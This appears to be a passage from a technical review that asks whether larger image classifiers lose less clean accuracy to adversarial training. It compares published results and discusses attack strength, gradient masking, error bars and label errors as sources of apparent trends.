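On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger network loses more accuracy to robustness than the smaller one when both have the same training budget, but less when both have the same robust accuracy. With the same budget, the larger network was also more robust (39.6% compared with 36.8%), so part of its accuracy loss came from that extra robustness. Its trade-off curve also extends to higher robust accuracy than the smaller network's.

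The conclusion for Tiny-ImageNet changes again at lower levels of robustness. ResNet-18 trained at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 sets the three levels in this table:

| Required robust accuracy at 8/255 | Cost, ResNet-18 | Cost, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 33.5% | 5.0 points | 5.4 points |
| 36.8% | 8.9 points | 7.8 points |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the cost grows with model size at the two lower levels of robust accuracy and shrinks at the highest. The two cost curves cross at about 34% robust accuracy, although the larger network has higher clean accuracy at every level. The exact crossing point is uncertain because it is interpolated from only five training budgets, and Hou and Liu don't report how much results vary between runs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the larger network has a lower cost at all four levels that ResNet-18's training budgets provide.

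On CIFAR-10, the exchange rate also depends on the range of robust accuracy over which it is measured. Over the range that ResNet-18 covers, from 36.6% to 43.1%, the larger network loses only 0.53 clean points per robust point gained, compared with 0.68 for ResNet-18. Comparing the two networks over the same increase in training budget, from 4/255 to 8/255, would suggest that the exchange rate gets worse with size, because the larger network then loses 0.85 and ResNet-18 still loses 0.68. But the larger network starts that increase from a higher robust accuracy.

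### Comparing at the same clean accuracy

Researchers can also compare the robustness of models at a fixed clean accuracy. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* for randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Studies usually compare such defences with the same amount of noise. Nandi and colleagues object that training methods then differ in clean accuracy, and a user can't easily say whether a more robust but less accurate model is better. They adjust the noise until each method reaches a required clean accuracy and then compare robustness.

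Comparing robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy works well for defences of one size. Across sizes it favours large models, because they can give up all of their extra clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. Allowing every size the same loss of clean accuracy relative to its own standard model avoids this. On Tiny-ImageNet, with an allowed loss of 5 points, ResNet-18 reaches 33.5% robust accuracy and WideResNet-28-10 reaches about 31.1%. With 8.9 points, they reach 36.8% and 38.1%. The larger network is more robust only at the larger allowance, which matches the crossing curves of accuracy loss.

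### Reducing a curve to one number

When curves cross, a single summary number can still rank them, but only by giving some parts of the curve more importance than others. Hypervolume is a common summary in problems with several goals. For clean and robust accuracy, it is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a chosen reference point to each trained model's result:

hypervolume = area of the union of all rectangles from (c₀, r₀) to (cᵢ, rᵢ)

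Here cᵢ and rᵢ are the clean and robust accuracy of model i, and the reference point (c₀, r₀) sets the lowest values that count. For Wu and colleagues' TRADES networks, hypervolume rises by 2% between widths 5 and 10 if the reference point is zero on both axes, and by 26% if it is 80% clean and 50% robust accuracy. The increase is larger because the higher reference point excludes the large area that both widths cover. When frontiers cross, moving the reference point can also change which size has the larger hypervolume.

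Averaging the accuracy cost over a range of robust accuracies has the same weakness, because the choice of range can reverse the trend. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average cost over robust accuracies from 0 to 36.8% rises from 2.3 points for ResNet-18 to 3.0 for WideResNet-28-10. Over the narrower range from 33.5% to 36.8%, it falls from 6.9 points to 6.6.

Some published area measures are not calculated from clean and robust accuracy. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) calculate a hypervolume from the size of the perturbation and the model's confidence in the right answer. By this measure, a ResNet-18 with 57.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 scores 0.4292, and a WideResNet-28-10 with 72.4% scores 0.4286. When Guo and colleagues left synthetic images out of their own training method, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.56 while robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8%.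 They suggest that the model had become overconfident. A trend in this hypervolume is therefore weak evidence of how the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy changes.

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) uses the area under a curve of accuracy against perturbation size, counting only up to the point where accuracy falls too low for the model to be useful. With that threshold set at 70% on CIFAR images, a network trained with a moderate budget scored higher than networks trained with larger budgets. McCoppin and colleagues note that without the threshold, the measure would favour training with larger budgets because it would count the gains at low accuracy.

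The threshold also affects comparisons between model sizes. With a threshold of 50%, Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained at 8/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, stays usable up to a perturbation of about 0.5/255, and the larger network up to 2.9/255, nearly six times as much. With a threshold of 40%, the limits are about 5.5/255 and 7.8/255, so the larger network's limit is only 1.4 times as high.

Even a simple average of clean and robust accuracy implies an exchange rate between them. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) ranks training methods by the ordinary mean of the two accuracies and by NRR, their harmonic mean, 2 × clean × robust / (clean + robust). In the ordinary mean, a point of robust accuracy counts as much as a point of clean accuracy. In the harmonic mean, it counts as much as (clean/robust)² points of clean accuracy, or about 2.6 for a model with 82% clean and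 51% robust accuracy.

These two scores rank weights 6 and 18 differently for Wu and colleagues' width-10 network. Raising the weight from 6 to 18 loses 1.2 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained, which lowers the ordinary mean from 69.5 to 69.3 but raises the harmonic mean from 66.1 to 66.9. Someone who knows how often attacks will occur, and how much harm each mistake does, can choose a more defensible rate for trading clean accuracy against robust accuracy.

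### How close are trained networks to the frontier?

A sweep finds the best trade-offs that one training method reaches. Other methods may do better, and the gap may depend on model size. In Wu and colleagues' results, for example, the Mądry loss with weight 2 gives 85.41% clean and 55.78% robust accuracy at width 10, better on both counts than TRADES at weight 6 or 9. At width 5, TRADES at weight 6 has higher robust accuracy than every tested setting of the Mądry loss with equal or lower clean accuracy. A size comparison that used only one loss would mix these differences between losses into the apparent effect of width.

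A training run can also produce a model that falls short of the frontier. Hou and Liu's ResNet-18, trained with TRADES at a low weight, had 91.5% clean accuracy and only 3.3% robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had reached 26.5% robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy with the same loss function, so the lower result probably isn't on the frontier. Including it in a curve would greatly exaggerate the exchange rate at low robustness, because robust accuracy would seem to fall sharply for a very small gain in clean accuracy.

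Changing the training data can also move results outward. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that a network classifies correctly but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget succeeds. Weakening the perturbations on these images barely affected robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other images greatly reduced robustness. Part of the accuracy lost in ordinary adversarial training is therefore avoidable. Wang and colleagues ran this test on ResNet-18, which leaves open whether larger networks lose as much accuracy unnecessarily.

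Hou and Liu train one network for several perturbation budgets and give it the budget as an extra input. With the budget input fixed at 8/255, their ResNet-18 has 87.4% clean and 45.2% robust accuracy, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for ordinary adversarial training, and it uses only 4.6% more parameters. Their main results list 93.9% clean accuracy alongside the same 45.2%, but the two figures use different budget settings, each chosen to match the test. The pair isn't a point on the frontier, because achieving both requires information about whether the network is under attack.

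### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Developers can also add points to a frontier without training a new network. If they choose at random between a standard and a robust model for each input, the average clean and robust accuracy give a point on the straight line between the two models' results. A frontier that includes these mixtures is therefore never below that line.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do much better by combining the two models' predicted probabilities:

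mixed prediction = (1 − α) × standard model + α × robust model

The mixing weight α lies between ½ and 1. The method relies on many robust classifiers being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The standard model can therefore correct the robust model's low-confidence mistakes on clean images, while the robust model's confident correct predictions can outweigh the standard model's errors on attacked images.

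The mixture is certain to keep the robust model's answer if that answer's probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least (1 − α)/α, even under attack. With α = 0.8, the required margin is 0.25. A higher α protects more answers but lets the standard model correct fewer mistakes. Developers can therefore move along a curve after training by changing α. Bai and colleagues also transform the robust model's outputs to exaggerate the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers.

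On CIFAR-100, their mixture had 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best single robust model and 0.87 points less robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack and attacks designed for the mixture. It gained about 9 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it lost. Choosing at random between Hou and Liu's standard and most robust ResNet-18 on the same dataset would gain about 1 point for each point lost.

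A mixture contains both a standard and a robust network, so when models are compared at equal parameter counts, its baseline should be a standard model as large as the two combined. Enlarging only the standard network could raise clean accuracy and make the accuracy lost to robustness appear to shrink, even if the robust network hasn't changed. The two networks can learn from different data. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues' mixture also benefits from pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Reports of a trend across mixtures should therefore give the size and training data of both networks, as well as the mixing weight.

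## Can an apparent trend come from the attack or from chance?

In Hou and Liu's results on Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 8.9 points of accuracy and the larger WideResNet-28-10 lost 7.8 points at the same robust accuracy. The 1.1-point difference could be a real advantage of size, but it could also arise because the attack worked less well on the larger network or because of which images happened to be in the test set.

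### Attacks that work less well on larger networks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, so an attack that gets weaker as networks grow makes the larger ones look more robust than they are. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found an example on CIFAR-10. They trained undefended networks of several widths and attacked them with PGD. The widest network, 16 times as wide as the narrowest, was 10.14 points more accurate under attack. When they corrected faults in the attack, the advantage fell to 0.41 points.

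The main fault was a vanishing gradient. PGD follows the gradient of the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. If p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss to zero, the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a constant can cause this without changing any of its predictions. Croce and Hein divided one published model's scores by a constant, and PGD then succeeded on many more images. Lee and Chandrakasan's correction aims the attack at the second most likely class, for which the loss is not close to zero.

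This kind of failure, called gradient masking, can distort a size comparison in either direction. When Lee and Chandrakasan removed weights from a large undefended network, its accuracy under attack seemed to fall by more than 25 points, but with the corrected attack it fell by less than 1. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the smaller networks seemed to gain 3.5 points, and the correction reduced this gain to less than 0.4. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, likewise concluded that extra capacity helps undefended networks against gradient-based attacks without making them truly robust.

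The number of attack steps can also matter. Under five steps of PGD, a network that Lee and Chandrakasan trained with very strong weight decay had 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for one trained without it. Under 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1%. If larger networks need more steps, using a fixed number will overstate their robustness. But *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that most successful PGD attacks on images need relatively few steps, even against defended models.

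Adversarially trained networks are less prone to these faults. Lee and Chandrakasan's corrections lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet only from 65.6% to 64.8%. They didn't test whether the drop depends on the size of such networks.

How much measured robust accuracy drops under AutoAttack, compared with a weaker attack, depends on the training method. Bartoldson and colleagues note that their 40-step PGD attack gives results about 1 point higher than AutoAttack. For a fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a 50-step attack gives 51.3% and AutoAttack 42.4%. The choice of attack can also change which method looks better. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares two additions to adversarial training on the same small network. Its own method scores 1 point higher than the other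 under 100-step PGD (56.4% to 55.4%) but 1 point lower under AutoAttack (48.6% to 49.6%).

Some published defences have failed completely. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a group of networks with a reported robust accuracy of 48%. Larger attack steps lowered this to 26%, more steps to 10%, and repeated attempts with a second attack to 0%. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a model had a measured robust accuracy of 90.8% but a true one below 20%, because an added front end masked its gradients.

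Repeating the same attack won't reveal such errors. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on a model with 62.82% robust accuracy, the standard deviation was 0.016 points, but a weak attack can be just as consistent. A better check, from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. Researchers studying scale would need to do this at every model size.

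Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it comes to the worst case, so a high score may result from a strong defence or a weak attack. They run a large pool of attacks and keep the smallest change that fools the model on each image. This gives a stricter reference, although an attack outside the pool might find a smaller change.

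### How an error in robust accuracy changes the cost

The standard model's clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attack, but the cost does, because researchers have to compare models at the same robust accuracy. If an attack overstates a network's robust accuracy by e points, the network has to move e points further along its frontier to be as robust as it seemed. With q as the exchange rate,

understatement of the cost ≈ q × e

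On Tiny-ImageNet, Hou and Liu's larger network loses about 0.8 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it gains near the level used for the comparison. If their PGD attack measured ResNet-18's robust accuracy correctly but overstated the larger network's by 1.4 points, the larger network's true loss of clean accuracy would be 7.8 + 0.8 × 1.4, or 8.9 points, and the advantage of size would disappear.

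An equal error at both sizes can also distort the trend. Suppose the attack overstates both networks' robust accuracy by 1 point, and the exchange rate is 2.5 for the small network and 1 for the large one. The attack then understates their accuracy costs by 2.5 points and 1 point, respectively. With a stronger attack, the measured cost would shrink faster with size.

### Image resolution and the perturbation budget

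Larger networks often take larger images, so a fixed budget per pixel value allows a larger overall change. An attacker who moves each of n pixel values by ε makes a change of Euclidean length ε√n. This length is 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, and 6.1 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image with 150,528 values and a budget of 4/255. The ImageNet budget is half as large per pixel value but allows a change 3.5 times as long.

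If a larger network takes images with twice the height and width, a fixed ℓ∞ budget allows a change with twice the ℓ2 norm. A fixed ℓ2 budget halves the typical change per pixel. Neither budget keeps the attacker's task the same at both resolutions.

Sun and colleagues resized the images for undefended networks and found that robustness generally fell as the images got larger, although under most attacks it was also poor for very small images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions whether results on low-resolution images carry over to practical vision systems. Researchers can avoid confusing the effects of resolution with those of model size by using the same resolution for every model.

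Even at a fixed resolution, the ranking of models can depend on the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 and found that 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Two network sizes could also swap places, so a trend measured at a budget of 8/255 may not hold at 4/255.

### The standard error of a change in cost

Even with a perfect attack, a test set is only a sample of the images a model might meet. Suppose that researchers test four models on 10,000 images. The table gives each result with its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for accuracy p on n images:

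| | Standard model | Robust model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 93% ± 0.26 | 79% ± 0.41 | 14 points ± 0.48 |
| Large | 95% ± 0.22 | 87% ± 0.34 | 8 points ± 0.40 |

The change in accuracy cost is (93 − 79) − (95 − 87) = 6 points. If the four results are independent, their squared standard errors add up, which gives the change a standard error of 0.63 points. The 95% interval runs from 4.8 to 7.2 points, so chance in the choice of images can't explain this trend.

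A smaller trend would be harder to confirm. At these accuracies, researchers would need about 31,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change at the 5% significance level. CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet each have 10,000 test images. Hou and Liu's 1.1-point difference would be less than two standard errors even at the accuracies in the table, and standard errors grow as accuracy approaches 50%.

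In practice all four models classify the same images, and they tend to fail on the same hard ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this by analysing differences question by question. For robustness, researchers can score each answer as 1 or 0 and calculate for each image

d = (small standard − small robust) − (large standard − large robust)

The average of d is the change in cost, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If every pair of models in the example had a correlation of 0.4, the standard error would fall from 0.63 points to 0.49. This calculation needs each model's result on each image, which a table of accuracies doesn't provide.

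Pairing reduces the error only when researchers also account for repeated measurements. Three training runs tested on the same 10,000 images don't give 30,000 independent results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions. In one language-model test, the clustered errors were three times as large as the simple ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, reports that evaluation scores still commonly lack error bars. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

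### Variation between training runs

Retraining a network with a different random starting point and order of images slightly changes its accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a standard CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times. Its accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points and a 1.4-point gap between the best and worst runs.

Most of this variation didn't reflect real differences in quality. Jordan split the test set in half and found that the best quarter of runs on one half were 0.02 points better than average on the other. The estimated variance in accuracy on new images was about a twentieth of the variance on the test set, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. The standard errors in the table already cover the rest of the variation, so training variation adds almost nothing to them for standard networks.

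Robust networks may vary more between training runs. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the spread over three runs at a small budget is 0.07 to 0.41 points for clean accuracy and 0.37 to 0.68 points for robust accuracy. If the true clean accuracy of both robust networks in the example varied by 0.4 points between runs, the standard error of the change in accuracy cost would rise to √(0.63² + 0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.84 points. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the spread in such results also comes from chance in the test set. Averaging over several training runs would reduce the error from variation between runs, but using more test images would not.

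Variation in robust accuracy also affects the cost, through the exchange rate. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation was 0.06 points for clean accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robust accuracy at one budget. They used ordinary training and verified only 100 images per network, so adversarially trained networks probably vary far less. But similar clean accuracy doesn't guarantee similar robustness. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, and none reported a confidence interval.

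Researchers can test all these sources of chance together with a null test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this by comparing two samples from the same model. For robustness, researchers could train the small pair of networks, one standard and one robust, twice and calculate how much the accuracy lost to robustness changes from the first pair to the second. The true change is zero, so the measured change shows how large a trend chance alone can produce.

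### Ratios and label errors near 100% accuracy

The error ratio is especially unreliable when the standard model makes few mistakes. An error rate of 0.5% is 50 of 10,000 images, and chance gives this count a standard deviation of about √50, or 7 images. That is 14% of the count, so the ratio also varies by about 14%. The ratio of 13.7 from Bunzel's 2023 figures for CIFAR-10 has this 0.5% error rate as its denominator. Allowing only for chance in the 50 errors, its 95% interval is about 10 to 18. The log-odds gap has the same problem when accuracy is near 100%.

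Some of the 50 errors may be due to wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and had five people check each one. It confirmed 54 label errors in the CIFAR-10 test set, or 0.54% of the images. For 18 of these, most of the checkers agreed on a different label, and for most of the others they reached no agreement. A model with only 50 errors must therefore match some of the labels that the checkers rejected.

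Label errors that count against both a standard and a robust model cancel in the point gap but not in the error ratio. Suppose that Bunzel's standard model and an average robust model are both marked wrong on the 18 images whose labels have an agreed correction. Removing these images cuts the standard model's errors from 50 to 32 and the robust model's from 684 to 666. The difference is still 634 images, but the ratio rises from 13.7 to 20.8.

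Label errors could also create a trend with size. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce wrong labels more often than smaller ones, which inflates their measured accuracy. If this held only for standard networks, their measured accuracy would rise faster with size than their true accuracy, and the accuracy gap between standard and robust networks would appear to grow. On CIFAR-10 the effect could be at most about half a percentage point. On ImageNet, where 5.8% of the labels are wrong, it could be larger, although correcting the labels didn't change the ranking of the models in that study.

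### Number of sizes and unequal tuning

A straight line passes through any two results, so two model sizes can show a change in the accuracy cost but not whether it continues. Three sizes are not much better, because even if the cost didn't depend on size, it would decrease from each size to the next by chance one time in six. With five sizes, this would happen one time in 120.

Testing more model sizes also shows how far results scatter around a trend. If researchers estimate the scatter from the results, the 95% interval for the slope of a straight line extends 12.7 standard errors to each side with three sizes, 3.2 with five and 2.4 with eight. Bartoldson and colleagues used eight sizes, but they chose the learning rate and batch size according to the amount of data, not the size of the network, so their settings may have suited some sizes better than others.

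Small networks take less compute to train, so researchers can try more settings on them. Suppose that all settings are equally good and chance gives the results a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of 20 runs will be about 0.75 points above average, and the best of five about 0.47. Reporting the best of 20 small networks and the best of five large ones gives the small network an undeserved advantage of almost 0.3 points. Using separate images to choose the settings removes this bias, but the small network may still have better settings.

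Error bars based on test images don't cover such differences in training. From ResNet-50 to Wide ResNet-50-2 on ImageNet, the accuracy cost fell by 3.3 points in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* but rose by 1.6 points in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of each change is only about 0.4 points if the results are independent. The random selection of test images is therefore unlikely to explain either change, even though the two are in opposite directions.

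These differences can be large even when researchers try to follow the same recipe. In their failed reproduction, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote their own training code from the published descriptions and checked it against the released code, but their WideResNet-70-16 fell 3.66 points short of the published robust accuracy, more than five times the standard error from the choice of test images. They suspect that the published methods depend on small details of the training setup.

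In Hou and Liu's larger network, one point of robust accuracy typically trades for 0.5 to 0.8 points of clean accuracy, so a shortfall of 3.66 points in robust accuracy is worth 2 to 3 points of clean accuracy. WideResNet-70-16 was the largest of the four sizes that Debenedetti and colleagues trained. If the smaller networks matched their published results and only this one fell short, robustness would appear to reduce clean accuracy more as networks grow. Debenedetti and colleagues give no confidence intervals because repeating every run would have taken too much computation, with a single run of their largest network taking more than 16 days on four GPUs.

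## Why do studies of image classifiers reach opposite conclusions?

Mądry and colleagues concluded that withstanding strong attacks requires a much larger network than ordinary classification does. Sun and colleagues concluded that extra capacity brings no real robustness. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that extra compute helps adversarial training much less than standard training, and Prach and Lampert concluded that the amount of training data matters most. These conclusions are all about robustness, and none establishes whether the clean-accuracy cost shrinks. But several studies of network size published enough accuracy figures to calculate that cost, and the results agree more closely than the conclusions do.

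### Studies that include standard networks

Mądry and colleagues compared two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10. The larger has layers ten times as wide, so it has about 100 times as many parameters. They trained each size both normally and against seven-step PGD at 8/255.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, varied depth instead, training ImageNet networks from 152 layers (ResNet-152) to 638 (ResNet-638). Their perturbation budget of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet. But their attack is targeted, so it must push each image into one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake. They used 30 attack steps in training and 2,000 in testing. They concluded that a 152-layer network, which is deep for ordinary classification, is still shallow for adversarial training.

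Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXts with 29, 50 and 89 million parameters on ImageNet against a two-step attack at 4/255. The versions used here first process the image with a few small overlapping convolutions, whereas the original design cuts it into patches. Among their standard networks with this kind of first stage, the three small ones, including one ConvNeXt, scored between 79.2% and 80.9%, and the four larger ones scored between 81.6% and 82.6%. The table uses these ranges for the standard ConvNeXts, so it also gives the loss of accuracy as a range.

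| Network | Standard, clean | Robust, clean | Robust accuracy | Cost in points | Retained share | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 79.4% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 85.7% | 2.82 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 45.8% | 7.9 | 91.7% | 2.65 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 78.9% | 62.1% | 42.2% | 16.8 | 78.7% | 1.80 |
| ResNet-338, ImageNet | 79.4% | 65.4% | 44.6% | 14.0 | 82.4% | 1.68 |
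| ConvNeXt-T, ImageNet | 79.2–80.9% | 69.1% | 47.5% | 10.1–11.8 | 85–87% | 1.49–1.62 |
| ConvNeXt-S, ImageNet | 81.6–82.6% | 74.1% | 52.4% | 7.5–8.5 | 90–91% | 1.41–1.49 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 81.6–82.6% | 75.3% | 54.4% | 6.3–7.3 | 91–92% | 1.34–1.42 |

In each group, the largest network loses less clean accuracy to robustness than the smallest, whether the loss is measured in percentage points, as the share of accuracy retained, or as a ratio of error rates. Robust accuracy also rises with size in every group, so the larger networks would have lost even less clean accuracy if they had traded their extra robustness for it. Robust accuracy isn't comparable between groups because the attacks and their budgets differ.

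The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker than it looks. The robust network's clean accuracy rose by 7.9 points between the two sizes. The small standard network misclassified only 7.3% of the images, so even a perfect large one could not have matched that gain, and the accuracy gap had to shrink. The ratio of robust to standard error could have moved either way, and it fell only from 2.82 to 2.65. With 10,000 test images, that change is about one standard error if the four results are independent, so it may be chance.

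A training failure can also exaggerate the trend. After PGD training, Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks for handwritten digits gave every image the same label, which is correct for only about a tenth of the digits. A study that started from one of these networks would show a very large fall in the accuracy loss at the next size up.

On ImageNet, increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers raised the standard ResNet's accuracy by 0.5 points and the robust ResNet's by 3.3. Neither was close to 100%, so the limit on accuracy didn't force the standard network to gain less. The result depends on how well the standard networks were trained. If better training had let the standard ResNet-338 gain 3.3 points as well, the accuracy cost of robustness would not have shrunk. This is plausible because the standard accuracy of another large ImageNet network, Wide ResNet-50-2, differs by 4.5 points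 between two studies.

Xie and Yuille's deepest robust network, ResNet-638, has 67.2% clean accuracy in their results table, though their text gives 68.7%. A standard ResNet-638 would need at least 81.2% for the gap in clean accuracy between the two to match ResNet-338's. Xie and Yuille found that standard accuracy hardly improved beyond 200 layers, so the gap probably kept shrinking, to around 12 points.

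The robust ConvNeXt gained 6.2 points from the smallest size to the largest, while the standard one gained between 0.7 and 3.4, so the accuracy gap between them shrank by at least 2.8 points. Singh and colleagues tested on 5,000 images, which gives the change in the gap a standard error of about 1.2 points if the results are independent.

That comparison uses networks that had 50 passes of adversarial training. Singh and colleagues also trained the smallest network for 300 passes and the largest for 250. After this longer training, the largest robust network was only 3.2 points more accurate than the smallest, because the extra passes had added 3.6 points to the small network and 0.6 to the large one. If the standard networks are kept the same, the accuracy gap between standard and robust networks could have fallen by 2.5 points or risen by 0.2 as size increased. A researcher who trained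 every size briefly would therefore overestimate how much size narrows the gap. But the large network was also 6.7 points more robust than the small one, so at equal robustness the gap probably still shrank.

Hou and Liu's 2026 experiment, described earlier, also includes standard networks at both sizes. At equal robustness, the accuracy loss was smaller for the larger networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on Tiny-ImageNet it was smaller only at the highest level of robustness.

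All these comparisons match networks by size, but the robust networks took more compute to train. By Bartoldson and colleagues' counting rule, a training iteration with Xie and Yuille's 30-step attack takes about 21 times as much compute as an ordinary one, and an iteration with a two-step attack takes about 2.3 times as much. At equal compute, the accuracy gap between ordinary and robust networks would be wider in both studies, and it would probably widen more in Xie and Yuille's. Within each study, the compute ratio is the same at every network size, so it affects how wide the gap is more than how the gap changes as networks grow.

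### Twelve robust networks without standard ones

The most detailed grid of sizes has no standard networks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* reports results for 12 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, with 28 to 46 layers and width multipliers of 10 to 20. Each size was trained against ten-step PGD at 8/255, once with CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs. The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest. These are the results for the four corners of the grid:

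| Network | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| WideResNet-28-20 | 86.87% | 51.78% | 91.63% | 59.90% |
| WideResNet-46-10 | 85.98% | 52.02% | 91.71% | 59.40% |
| WideResNet-46-20 | 87.22% | 53.24% | 92.08% | 61.14% |

The paper concludes that larger networks are more robust, and that deeper ones can do better than wider ones with the same number of parameters. The results support this, but they can't show how the accuracy lost to robustness changes with size, because the grid doesn't measure how much accuracy standard networks gain as they grow.

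Bunzel uses 96.0% as the accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10, and borrowing that baseline gives some limits on how the gap between standard and robust accuracy changed with size. Without extra data, the robust network gained 2.4 points of clean accuracy from the smallest size to the largest. The gap in points therefore shrank if a standard WideResNet-46-20 would score below 98.4%. The ratio of robust to standard error shrank only if that standard network would score below 96.6%. Between those two accuracies, the gap in points shrinks while the error ratio rises.

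The gain in clean accuracy is also uncertain. Across ten training runs of the smallest network without extra data, clean accuracy had a spread of 1.2 points and robust accuracy had a spread of 0.23. The gain from size was 2.4 points in both, about twice the spread for clean accuracy and ten times the spread for robust accuracy. Most of the gain in clean accuracy also came from the first increase in width, to WideResNet-28-15, which already had 86.91%. The grid is therefore a poor test of whether clean accuracy improves with size, though it is a good test for robust accuracy.

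Comparing the networks at equal robustness would favour the largest one. In one variant of the training method, the attack maximises the change in the network's output instead of its error. This gave WideResNet-28-10 88.21% clean and 48.53% robust accuracy, a gain of about 1.5 clean points for each robust point lost. If the largest network could trade at the same rate, giving up its 2.4 extra points of robustness would add about 3.6 points of clean accuracy. It would then lead the smallest network by 6.0 clean points, while a standard network that starts at 96.0% can gain at most 4.0. By this estimate, at equal robustness, robust training must lower clean accuracy by fewer points in the largest network than in the smallest, although the rate comes from a single variant at one size and clean accuracy is noisy.

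### Thirty-six undefended models

The largest comparison across sizes, from September 2025, measures something else. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 public image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. It reports a fitted line:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

The attack success rate is the percentage of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after someone alters them. The formula uses the average rate over six categories of alteration. One is random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness. Two are geometric patterns laid over the image, like those in the image puzzles websites use to block bots. The other three are manipulations with objects from another image collection, artificial corruptions, and shifts in style such as artistic renditions.

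The line does show that, among widely used models, larger ones tend to cope better with changes that nobody designed against them. Comparisons within a family are more convincing because fewer other things vary. For example, the four DINOv2 models all learned from the same 142 million unlabeled images, and the changes' success rates against them fall consistently as the models grow from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters.

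But the line can't show how the accuracy cost changes, because none of the 36 models had adversarial training, so there are no robust counterparts to compare them with. The study did fine-tune ResNet-50 on images with geometric masks, in three versions, but one model size can't show a trend.

The line also doesn't measure robust accuracy as most of the other studies define it. None of the six categories involves a search for the change that does the most damage to a particular model, and the changes have no size limit. An attacker with access to the model could do far more damage, but averaging across categories would hide this. If the study had added a seventh category, a white-box attack that succeeds on every image at every model size, the slope would have fallen only from 13.4 to 11.5 points per tenfold increase in size, and larger models would still have appeared more robust. The paper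 recommends testing whether the trend holds for gradient-based attacks.

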